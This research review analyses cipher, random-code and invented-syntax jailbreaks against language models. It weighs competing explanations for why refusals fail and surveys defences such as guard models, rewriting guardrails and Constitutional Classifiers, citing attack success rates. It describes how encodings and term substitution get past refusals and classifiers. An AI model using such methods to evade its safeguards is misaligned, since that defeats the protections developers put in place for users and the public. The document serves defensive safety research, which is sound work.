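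Huang and colleagues propose the second explanation, computational overload. To answer in a random code, a model has to translate into and out of the code, work out an answer, and judge whether the request is harmful, all at once. If translation takes up most of its limited computation, the model gets worse at both working out an answer and judging harm.

The third explanation, from Upadhayay and Behzadan, is that safety depends on language. Developers do most safety training in English, so a model may refuse reliably only while it favours English tokens. A prompt that pushes it into another language would then weaken its refusals.

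The explanations make different predictions about prompts that separate unfamiliarity, difficulty and the language of the reply.

| Explanation | Easy but unfamiliar notation | Plain English request beside a hard, harmless task | Unfamiliar notation, reply in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalisation | Fewer refusals | Refusals mostly hold | Fewer refusals |
| Computational overload | Refusals mostly hold | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals only if the notation is hard |
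| Language-dependent safety | Fewer refusals only if the reply leaves English | Refusals mostly hold | Refusals mostly hold |

More than one of these explanations could be true, and competing objectives may add to them. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt also describe this effect, in which training to follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse. When they told GPT-4 to avoid long words, which makes a professionally worded refusal unlikely, it gave harmful answers to 22% of 32 requests, up from 3%. An instruction to reply only in a new language could have the same effect, since a stock English refusal would break that instruction.

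### What happens as a code gets harder

Huang and colleagues base the overload explanation on their experiments with dispersion, the number of letters a code changes. For codes made of numbers, they sorted the failures of Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini by type.

As dispersion rose, refusals fell to zero and the success rate climbed. At still higher dispersion, the success rate also fell to zero because the models could no longer interpret the code and produced incoherent or useless replies.

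The refusal counts may be slightly too low for the harder codes. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase from a fixed list, so they could have missed garbled refusals. The spelling correction should have limited this problem.

The researchers also tested how much ability the models kept when working in code. They encoded questions from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions. Each prompt contained the usual ten translated passages and ten questions with correct answers, also in code. The researchers replaced the answer labels A to D with pairs of symbols so that the code could not make them ambiguous.

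All four models tested, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, scored steadily lower as dispersion and encoding length increased. When a code replaced every letter with a four- or five-digit number, even Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost its ability to answer.

These scores show that harder codes make models worse at exams, but they don't show that translation uses up a limited capacity. A model that misreads every third word will do badly on an exam however much capacity it has left. The exams also don't test whether a model recognises harm, the ability that matters for this explanation.

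The rise and fall of the success rate is just as compatible with mismatched generalisation. Roughly speaking,

chance of success = chance of reading the request × chance of answering it once read

The table uses made-up numbers to show what follows.

| Difficulty of the code | Reads the request | Answers once it has read it | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99% | 5% | 5% |
| Low | 95% | 40% | 38% |
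| Moderate | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| High | 10% | 95% | 10% |

Success peaks in the middle, as it did in the experiments. Under the overload explanation, the rise in the third column happens because the model has too little capacity for judging harm, while under mismatched generalisation it happens because the coded text grows less like anything in safety training. A code with more dispersion is both harder to read and less like English, so the curve can't show which explanation is right.

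### How to tell overload from mismatch

The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the StructTransform study count against overload as a full explanation. SQL is easy for such a model and should leave it plenty of capacity, yet prompts in SQL drew far more harmful answers than prompts in Sylph, a syntax Claude had to learn on the spot. If difficulty weakened refusals, we would expect the opposite order. But mismatched generalisation also has trouble explaining why Claude refused most of the Sylph prompts, because Sylph was as absent from safety training as any notation could be.

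A result in *Jailbroken* might support the overload explanation. When the researchers surrounded a harmful request with many unrelated instructions, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 44% of requests and Claude v1.3 to 47%. They attribute this to mismatched generalisation, arguing that safety training did not cover such prompts, but it could equally be overload, since the models had more instructions to follow.

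*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* sets out to test mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists individually. Each added technique takes the prompt further from safety training but also gives the model more to undo, so combined attacks don't help to show which of the two effects is responsible.

A better experiment would change what the model has learned to refuse and keep the difficulty of the code constant. Researchers could train a model to refuse harmful requests in some random codes, then test it on new codes with the same dispersion and encoding length. They would also measure its MMLU scores in the new codes before and after training. If refusals returned while the scores stayed the same, a lack of capacity can't have been the main obstacle. If refusals returned only to the extent that the scores improved, a lack of capacity would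 look more likely.

A second experiment could keep the harmful request in plain English and have the model translate a harmless passage into a random code in the same reply. If overload is the cause, refusals should fall as the code gets harder. A control with an equally unusual but easy task would show how much of the fall was due to the prompt's strangeness.

Having the model decode the request into English before answering would be a less useful test, because refusals would probably increase under either explanation. Decoding first spreads the work over more tokens and also puts the request into the language used in safety training.

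The first experiment requires a model whose safety training the researchers control. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt did not have that control over GPT-4 or Claude, and they acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly.

### Do refusals depend on English tokens?

Upadhayay and Behzadan examined the internals of four versions of a small Llama 3 model that they had fine-tuned on harmless text. Two versions learned Newari, a language of Nepal with little text online, and two learned Reverse Newari, in which every word is spelled backwards. One version in each pair was also trained on translations between English and Newari, which made up 10% of its training data.

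They then asked each version 51 harmful questions in its new language and used a method called the logit lens to examine the first 100 tokens of every reply. The model processes text through 32 layers in sequence, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into a prediction of the next token. The logit lens also converts the outputs of earlier layers, showing which tokens are most probable at each layer. Upadhayay and Behzadan added up the probability each layer gave to English and to the new language, averaged over the reply.

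The new language began to gain probability only around layer 25. From that layer on, English tokens were more probable in safe replies than in unsafe ones in all four versions. The researchers conclude that English works as a "safety anchor" and that a late shift to the new language lets the model avoid its safeguards.

The versions trained with translations gave more unsafe replies than those trained without them, even though they favoured English more. If this explanation were right, they should have been safer.

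| Language | Translations in training | Unsafe replies out of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Newari | No | 36 |
| Newari | Yes | 47 |
| Reverse Newari | No | 14 |
| Reverse Newari | Yes | 16 |

The difference for Reverse Newari is too small to mean much, but Newari's is substantial. Upadhayay and Behzadan suggest that the translations let the model use its English knowledge. If so, favouring English can also make a harmful answer easier to produce.

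Even within a single version, it is unclear whether the English tokens cause the refusal or result from it. A model that learned to refuse in English may represent English refusal phrases internally once the refusal is already determined. The measurements can't rule this out because they come from the reply, by which point the refusal may already be determined. Researchers could test the cause by strengthening or weakening the English tokens in the later layers and checking whether the refusals change.

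The finding may not apply to a model that learns a language from its prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights and can damage refusals in every language. After fine-tuning, the four versions gave unsafe answers to between 28 and 44 of 100 requests in plain English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never gave unsafe answers to such requests, and its weights stayed the same when a prompt taught it the made-up script. The paper has no layer analysis for Claude, whose weights are not public.

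Upadhayay and Behzadan also cite a study by Poppi and colleagues (2024) that conflicts with a strict version of their explanation. It found that models store safety information independently of language, so fine-tuning that damages safety in one language damages it in others too.

Varying the language of the request and the reply separately would test the idea without access to the weights. *Jailbroken* includes a small test of this kind with Base64. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3 of 32 requests when only the request was encoded, 2 when only the reply was, and 11 when both were. The language of the reply evidently mattered, as Upadhayay and Behzadan would expect, but it had little effect alone. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt conclude that encoding the request matters more than encoding the reply. However, that ranking rests on a difference of one request, and the order was reversed on Claude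 v1.3, which gave no harmful answers when only the request was encoded and one when only the reply was.

### How much does the model really learn from the prompt?

All three explanations assume that a model can learn a new language from its prompt. A successful reply is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because a code or syntax often leaves part of the request readable, and the model may be guessing the rest from that part.

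Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) separated learning from guessing in *ICL CIPHERS*. They took ordinary tasks, such as deciding whether a product review is positive, and replaced some of the words in the examples and the test question. In the learnable version, a word always had the same replacement, so "school" might become "apple" throughout. In the control version, the replacement was random every time, so there was nothing to learn. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures how much the model learned about the substitutions.

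With 20 demonstrations, the learnable version did better in 13 of 16 combinations of model and task, by up to 9.5 percentage points. It did equally well in one and slightly worse in two, so the abstract's claim that the gap is consistent "across the board" is a little too strong.

On Amazon reviews, Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.7% with random replacements, which it could not learn, and 72.3% with consistent ones. If the two labels are equally common, chance is 50%, so about two thirds of the model's advantage over chance came from the words that were still readable and the rest from learning the substitutions.

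More demonstrations usually widened the gap between the two versions. On the Amazon reviews, it grew from 4.7 points with five demonstrations to 10.1 with fifty, but on a sentence-completion task it shrank from 2.5 to 0.8. The gap was no larger in Llama 3.1 70B. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions left the gap about the same, so it had not removed the model's ability to learn a code.

The researchers also used the logit lens on Llama 3.1 8B. As the model processed more consistent replacements, its deeper layers began to rank the replacement word above the original. This did not happen with random replacements. The researchers call the trend promising but weak.

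The attacks set a different task from the one in *ICL CIPHERS*, where the model had to work out the substitutions from examples, whereas a bijection-learning prompt includes the full table of letters. The largest model in the study was also much weaker than today's best. The small gaps in that study therefore don't suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned little from the bijection-learning prompt, since it couldn't have written long, decodable answers by guessing.

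GPT-4o's results are more open to doubt because its codes left 18 letters unchanged. Huang and colleagues could have used a control like the one in *ICL CIPHERS*, giving GPT-4o a table that didn't match the code in the request. If GPT-4o still answered, it would have been reading damaged English rather than the code. The same test would work for an invented syntax. A researcher could give the target model a request in Symlogix with the wrong definition, or none, and see how often it answered.

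### Are more capable models more exposed?

A model can't answer a request it can't read, so greater ability can create a weakness. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3% of Base64 requests because it usually couldn't read them. It refused only 6%, and most of its other replies showed confusion. GPT-4 showed no confusion and gave harmful answers to 34%.

Other attacks showed the opposite trend. The most successful role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% to GPT-4 and none to Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. That training also led Claude to refuse a harmless request in the same role-play, and it didn't protect Claude against the other types of attack.

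Huang and colleagues make the stronger claim that bijection learning works better on the more capable models in a family. They plotted the success rate against the MMLU score for codes of varying difficulty, using 35 requests and six attempts. In the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, making a very hard code easier raised the success rate at first, because the model could understand more, but then lowered it as the model began to refuse. The more capable model in a family had a higher peak success rate and a higher MMLU score at that peak, so an attacker would get more answers from it, and probably better ones.

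The evidence for this pattern is limited. There were only 35 requests, so each one shifts the result by almost three percentage points, and the researchers looked for the best code on each model, which favours lucky results. In the main experiment, which used far more requests, the smaller model in a family was sometimes more vulnerable. Models in the same family may differ in safety training as well as ability.

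Google's Gemini models were an exception, because attacks on them kept succeeding more often as the codes got easier. This suggests that the models didn't refuse much more often when the text was close to ordinary English, so the code mainly made requests harder for them to understand. Maple and colleagues found a similar pattern in Mistral 7B. These results don't help decide between overload and mismatched generalisation, because both are explanations of how a code weakens refusals that would otherwise hold.

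Stronger safety training could reverse the trend. In the formula above, greater ability raises the chance that a model can read the request, but only up to 100%. Once a model can read nearly everything in a given code, the attack's success depends only on how likely the model is to answer, and training can reduce that likelihood. Claude often refused requests in Sylph that Llama 3.2 90B usually answered, which shows that a stronger model isn't necessarily more vulnerable to a new notation.

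The attacker can respond with a harder code. Huang and colleagues point out that some codes are too difficult for any model they tested but may become usable as models improve. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt likewise expected each increase in ability to make new forms of disguise possible, and they argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. The reversal would last only if training on today's codes generalised to the harder ones.

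If overload is the main reason these jailbreaks work, a fixed code should become less effective as models improve, because a stronger model can decode it with capacity to spare, whereas under mismatched generalisation it should keep working until developers extend safety training to cover it. Testing the same codes on several generations of one model family could help distinguish these two main explanations, provided the researchers knew how the safety training had changed.

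### What is a successful answer worth?

A model that answers in an invented language may give a worse answer than it would in English. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to measure the loss without grading dangerous instructions. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, then used jailbreaks to get around the refusals and checked whether the answers were right.

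In one version, they reworded the questions to appear harmful, for instance by asking about adding up bombs. To make sure the rewording itself wasn't the problem, they wrote parallel questions about things like unicorns and kept only those the model could solve in that form.

They define the loss, or jailbreak tax, as

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

and count only the questions that the model answered. If a model normally gets 90% right and gets 45% of its jailbroken answers right, the tax is 50%.

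The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks that prevented refusals about equally well. Many-shot jailbreaking reduced accuracy very little, while attacks that reword the request, such as PAIR, reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. An attack that gets answers to 90% of questions, with 10% of those answers right, yields fewer correct answers than one that gets answers to 40% of questions, with 90% of them right. None of the eight attacks in the study used an invented syntax or a random code. The closest was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili.

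In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured the same kind of loss on newer models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to five Claude models and tested the models on multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

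Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at maximum reasoning effort. The researchers advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model's answers much worse.

How well a model decodes the cipher explains much of the difference. In a sample of replies from three of the models, successful decoding was strongly correlated with correct answers (r = 0.793), and Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Jailbreaks that added more tokens to the prompt also did more damage, even among ciphers alone. This doesn't show that length is the cause, because difficult ciphers also tend to produce more tokens.

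For the stronger models, the loss tended to be greater on questions that required more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues suggest that decoding and reasoning may compete for the same capacity, which resembles the overload explanation. They didn't test this, and the pattern comes from only five sets of questions, which also differ in other ways. Even if they are right, decoding might reduce a model's capacity for reasoning without reducing its capacity for recognising harm.

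The loss in a real attack might be larger than these averages indicate. On a question with four options, a model that understands nothing still gets about 25% right, so a drop from 80% to guessing would register as a loss of only 69%. The model also has to make just one choice, whereas a useful harmful answer may need many correct steps. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average under some of the jailbreaks.

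Among the older results, the 86.3% success rate for bijection learning on Claude 3.5 Sonnet excludes many poor answers because humans reviewed them. The rates for Sylph and Symlogix exclude far fewer, so it is harder to judge how useful those attacks are to an attacker. For the most capable models of 2026, a successful attack probably yields an answer close to the model's normal standard, at least when the answer is short.

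## Which defences have been tested, and how do current models fare?

Developers can change the target model's training, have the model reason before it answers, or add separate checks on the prompt and the reply. Few published tests of these defences used an invented syntax or a random code. In those that did, many attacks still succeeded against most defences. The best results come from Anthropic's guard models, which hundreds of people tried to defeat, but those tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

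### Training that targets internal states

Yoosuf and colleagues built a benchmark from their attacks, with eight prompts for each of the 159 HarmBench requests, and tried each prompt once. The eight attacks include known formats, some with extra disguises, and the invented syntax Symlogix. They tested ordinary models and two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, each with a different defence.

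One defence, called circuit breakers, penalises the model during training for entering internal states associated with harmful output. The other, latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal activations in ways that make bad behaviour more likely, and trains the model to behave well anyway. Because neither method depends on a list of known disguises, both should have a better chance than ordinary refusal training against a new syntax, provided that a disguised request affects the model's internal states in much the same way as a plain one.

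At first, the combined attacks got no harmful answers from any of the models built on Llama 3 8B, apparently because the text encoding was too hard for such small models. After Yoosuf and colleagues switched to an easier encoding, at least one of the eight attacks succeeded on 90% or more of the requests. Latent adversarial training resisted the combined attacks better than circuit breakers, which surprised the researchers. A lower success rate could mean either that the model recognised the harm or that it had become worse at reading the encoding.

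The benchmark's main score counts a request as a success if any of the eight attacks works, so it can be much higher than the rate for a single attack. For example, if each attack works on exactly one of eight requests, the average rate is 12.5%. The main score is also 12.5% if all the attacks work on the same request, but 100% if each works on a different one.

Averaged across all the models, a single attack succeeded on 47.56% of requests, and at least one of the eight attacks succeeded on 93.46%. The latter figure was 100% for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B, although single attacks averaged only 57.33% and 54.71% on them. The sets of requests on which the attacks succeed may differ, but they must overlap a great deal, even though Yoosuf and colleagues call them "disjoint". An average of 57.33% means that a typical request to Claude succeeded with four or five of the eight attacks.

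The any-of-eight score is a reasonable way to measure the risk from an attacker who can try several notations, but it hides partial progress. A defence that blocked seven of the attacks every time would still have a 100% attack success rate if the eighth always worked. The score also doesn't measure how well a defence handles Symlogix, because the known formats could account for every success.

### Training against harmful demonstrations

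Ackerman and Panickssery combined input sanitisation with fine-tuning to defend Llama 3.1 8B against many-shot jailbreaking, in which demonstrations in the prompt teach the model to comply with harmful requests. Sanitisation removes the special markers for user and assistant from the user's input, so that a made-up dialogue no longer looks like a real one. The fine-tuning used about 4,000 examples, including long series of harmful demonstrations that end with the assistant responding properly.

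When the prompt contained 48 demonstrations of harmful answers, fine-tuning alone raised the share of appropriate replies from 56% to 98%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge. When the demonstrations showed an assistant insulting the user, the share rose from 4% to 100%. Unlike the training that Anil and colleagues examined, this fine-tuning also flattened the power law, so extra demonstrations helped the attacker much less or not at all.

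Ackerman and Panickssery think their training generalised better because half the attack examples used varied, made-up speaker labels. Without those examples, the model did not resist attacks beyond the kind it had trained on.

The fine-tuned model became less likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded harmful, and it did as well as before on the exercise with ones and zeros, which it could learn only from the prompt. The main drawback was in ordinary conversation, where Claude compared replies from the two versions and chose the original model's 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%.

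This defence probably wouldn't do much against an invented syntax, because it teaches the model not to continue a pattern of harmful answers, and a lesson in an invented syntax needn't contain any. The exercise with ones and zeros also shows that the model could still learn a new task from examples, which is the ability an invented syntax depends on. Removing that ability would take away something ordinary users rely on.

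The training method may transfer better than the trained model. If varied speaker labels helped the model generalise, varied notations might help it generalise its refusals of disguised requests. We can't tell from this experiment, which used a small model and attacks of at most 8,192 tokens, too few for a standard bijection-learning prompt.

### Reasoning before the answer

OpenAI trained its reasoning model o1 with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches the model to recall the relevant safety policies in its hidden reasoning and apply them before it answers. This could help against an invented syntax, because the model can work out what a request means before answering or refusing.

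Yoosuf and colleagues tested o1 in stages, trying each attack only on the requests for which every earlier attack had failed. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Attack | Requests tried | New successes | Success rate in this stage | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cypher, combined | 159 | 74 | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| SQL, combined | 85 | 31 | 36.5% | 66% |
| JSON | 54 | 11 | 20.4% | 72.95% |
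| Invented syntax | 43 | 8 | 18.6% | 77.9% |

The 77.9% success rate combines four attacks, and the invented syntax added only about 5 percentage points. It was not tried on the 116 requests that had already succeeded with other attacks, so its own success rate on the full set could be anywhere from 5% to 78%.

Even so, o1 resisted better than the other large models in the study. After all four stages, it had still not given a harmful answer to 35 requests, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B each gave at least one harmful answer to every request across eight attacks. The comparison favours o1 somewhat, because it faced only four attacks. Combined Cypher alone succeeded on 46.5% of requests to o1 and 96.9% of requests to Claude, but it had up to ten attempts at each request with Claude and only one with o1.

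Yoosuf and colleagues attribute o1's result to its repeated refinement of its reply and its training to recall safety policies. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two factors from each other or from those of the many other differences between o1 and Claude. A fairer test would run the same model with different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning also costs providers and researchers more money.

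### Rewriting the request in plain English

A provider can also separate the work of understanding a request from the work of answering it. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, start from the principle that if a model responds safely to a request in one form, it should respond safely to every other form with the same meaning. Models often fail this test, so the researchers propose converting unusual prompts into a form that safety training covers well. Their Structure Rewriting Guardrail has three steps:

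1. A model rewrites the prompt as a plain English instruction, without answering it.
2. The target model responds to the rewritten instruction.
3. If that response is a refusal, the user receives it. Otherwise, the target model answers the original prompt.

With the toy syntax for capital cities, the first step would turn the definition, the demonstrations and `Australia ~>` into something like "Name the capital of Australia". Because the target model would answer that request, it would then answer the original prompt. A harmful request would reach the target model in English, where its refusals are strongest.

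Broomfield and colleagues tested the guardrail on GPT-4o and published the work in the Findings of the ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2025. Their attacks spread the words of a request over several images, in one case with a word-substitution cipher, but did not use an invented syntax. For comparison, they ran NeMo Guardrails, a widely used Nvidia toolkit in which a language model checks the conversation.

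| System | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4o with NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| GPT-4o with Structure Rewriting | 6% | 17% |

Both guardrails stopped most of the attacks, but NeMo refused far more harmless prompts. The rewriting check did less well by itself, with a success rate of 14%. The full system does better because GPT-4o can still refuse when it sees the original prompt. The rise in false refusals from 13% to 17% is imprecise because the harmless set had only 90 different prompts.

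Rewriting should help against invented syntaxes because the prompt has to teach the syntax, and a model that can learn it well enough to answer in it can probably also translate it. Broomfield and colleagues recommend a rewriting model at least as capable as the target model, and they used GPT-4o for both. When the same model does both jobs, if it can't follow a syntax well enough to rewrite the prompt, it probably can't give a useful answer in that syntax either.

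The translation could still lose the harmful part of a request that is disguised in several ways. Rewriting also takes more computation, since a harmless prompt needs three model calls instead of one, plus a check for refusals. With a bijection-learning prompt, two of those calls would have to process the entire lesson.

Broomfield and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69.44% of harmless prompts in their unusual image formats, a problem that a low attack success rate can hide. The model seems to have treated the format itself as a sign of danger. This could also explain some of Claude's refusals in Sylph, which would make them weaker evidence that it recognised harmful meaning in a new language.

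### Must a guard model understand the code?

A guard model checks the conversation separately and can block it even if the target model would answer. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt think a guard must be as capable as the model it protects. For example, if the target model can read a random code and the guard can't, the guard can't tell a harmful request in that code from a harmless one, so it can only let both through or block both.

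Huang and colleagues tested this argument with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the target. They placed one guard on the input and another on the output, and instructed both to look for unsafe content in the whole conversation. They tried three models as guards, using the same random codes for each. Each test allowed up to six attempts per HarmBench request and one attempt at each of 100 harmless requests, also in code.

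| Guard model | Attack success rate | Harmless coded requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | Not applicable |
| GPT-4o-mini | About 65% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Near 0% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 64% | 0% |

The two weaker guards failed in opposite ways, as the argument predicts. GPT-4o-mini let most of the harmful conversations through, and Haiku blocked almost everything.

The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more surprising. The guard was the same model as the target, and so equally capable, yet it lowered the success rate by only about 10 points and tripled the number of model calls. A guard may need to be as capable as its target to tell harmful coded requests from harmless ones, but that wasn't enough here. Overload doesn't easily explain this failure, because a guard only has to give a verdict and doesn't have to write an answer in code.

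These guards were general-purpose models with instructions. Huang and colleagues did not train them to detect coded conversations, so the experiment doesn't show how well a specially trained guard of the same size would do.

Haiku's result may also be less bad than it looks. Huang and colleagues treat it as a failure because Haiku blocked 96% of the harmless requests, but those requests were in a random code, and very few ordinary users write to a chatbot that way. A provider might accept a guard that blocks nearly all coded requests if it doesn't block harmless ones in ordinary English, but the experiment doesn't show whether Haiku would meet that condition.

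The same policy would block more legitimate requests if a guard applied it to every prompt that teaches a new notation. Programmers often explain a private query language or configuration format to a model and ask for help with it, and their prompts can look much like the definition of Sylph.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained an input classifier to check the prompt and an output classifier to check the reply as the target model writes it. Besides harmful content, the input classifier learned to block prompts that try to set up coded communication, or to disguise the reply so that nobody could understand it without the prompt. A bijection-learning prompt does this, and a prompt that teaches an invented syntax may too, if the reply can't be understood without the syntax's definition.

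The classifiers are named after a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language for which content to allow and which to block. A language model uses the rules to write many harmless and harmful training examples, which the researchers then translate, paraphrase and combine with known jailbreaks. To cover a new kind of harm, they can change the rules and generate new training data.

To test an early version of this defence on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about weapons. About 183 people actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Their methods included encodings, role-play and demonstrations. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model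 without safeguards would give.

This version would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. An improved version, which guarded against questions about chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In an automated test that disguised attacks with methods such as ciphers and translation, it blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model's own safety training.

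The researchers also compared the layers of defence on a sample of the human testers' prompts. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Safety training lowered this to about 14%, the input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The figure without safety training is low because many testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the classifiers. Nearly all the protection on these prompts came from the classifiers, though the testers had designed the prompts to defeat this exact combination of classifiers and model.

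### Reading the reply together with its prompt

An output classifier that sees only the reply is vulnerable to invented languages. A reply such as `:Canberra:` is easy to understand, but one in a random code is unreadable without the table of letters. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had exploited this weakness in the earlier system by having the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones. Other attackers had split a harmful request into fragments.

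Attacks like these can make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with another. This large difference suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the reply together with the prompt. When a prompt teaches an invented language, the classifier sees the same lesson as the target model, so it no longer has to judge the reply without seeing the rules. It still has to learn the language from that lesson.

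This took more compute, so the researchers added a linear probe as a first check. The probe adds little compute because it runs a simple calculation on internal activations that the target model produces anyway. Only suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of the traffic, go on to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The probe may also help when the target model can decode a request that a guard model can't, because the target model's activations may contain some trace of the request's meaning.

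Human testers tried to get past four versions of the system and obtain answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Guarded model | Prompts sent | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 prompts | Computing cost, relative to the older system |
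|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% |
| Two-stage classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% |

The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

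The evidence that cost fell is much stronger than the evidence that security improved. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 prompts. If discoveries were random and independent, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests. Testers found one, two and five vulnerabilities in the three newer systems, and these differences are too small to rank the systems.

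A system may also have a universal jailbreak that testers in a paid contest don't find. They found none for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the contest did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Do the old success rates apply to current models?

The success rates for Sylph, Symlogix and random codes were measured on models from 2024, so they can't be assumed to hold for the models of 2026. Defenders now benefit from models that reason more before they answer and, in some cases, from guards that see the prompt and the reply together. But stronger models can also work through difficult notations with less loss of accuracy, as Zhu and colleagues found for ciphers, and this helps attackers. A new test could therefore find a rate well above or below the old ones.

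The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 come closest to a recent test of a suitable defence, but they pool every kind of attack without giving a separate rate for invented languages. They also measure something different from the older studies, because Cunningham and colleagues' count could leave out an attack that got a few harmful answers.

The classifiers in these tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Much of HarmBench concerns other subjects, such as cybercrime and harassment. The main defence against a harmful request on one of those subjects, written in an invented syntax, would be the target model's own refusals, unless the provider had other guards.

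The closest recent results for OpenAI's models are those Adversa AI reported for GPT-5.4, but they come from an attack that leaves the harmful request in plain English.

Developers publish safety reports called system cards with their new models, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own tests. The institute was among the outside groups that tested versions of Anthropic's new classifiers. To give a current success rate for invented languages, developers or the institute would have to test a specific, named one and report the result separately. An average over many jailbreaks could hide differences as large as the one between Sylph and SQL on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
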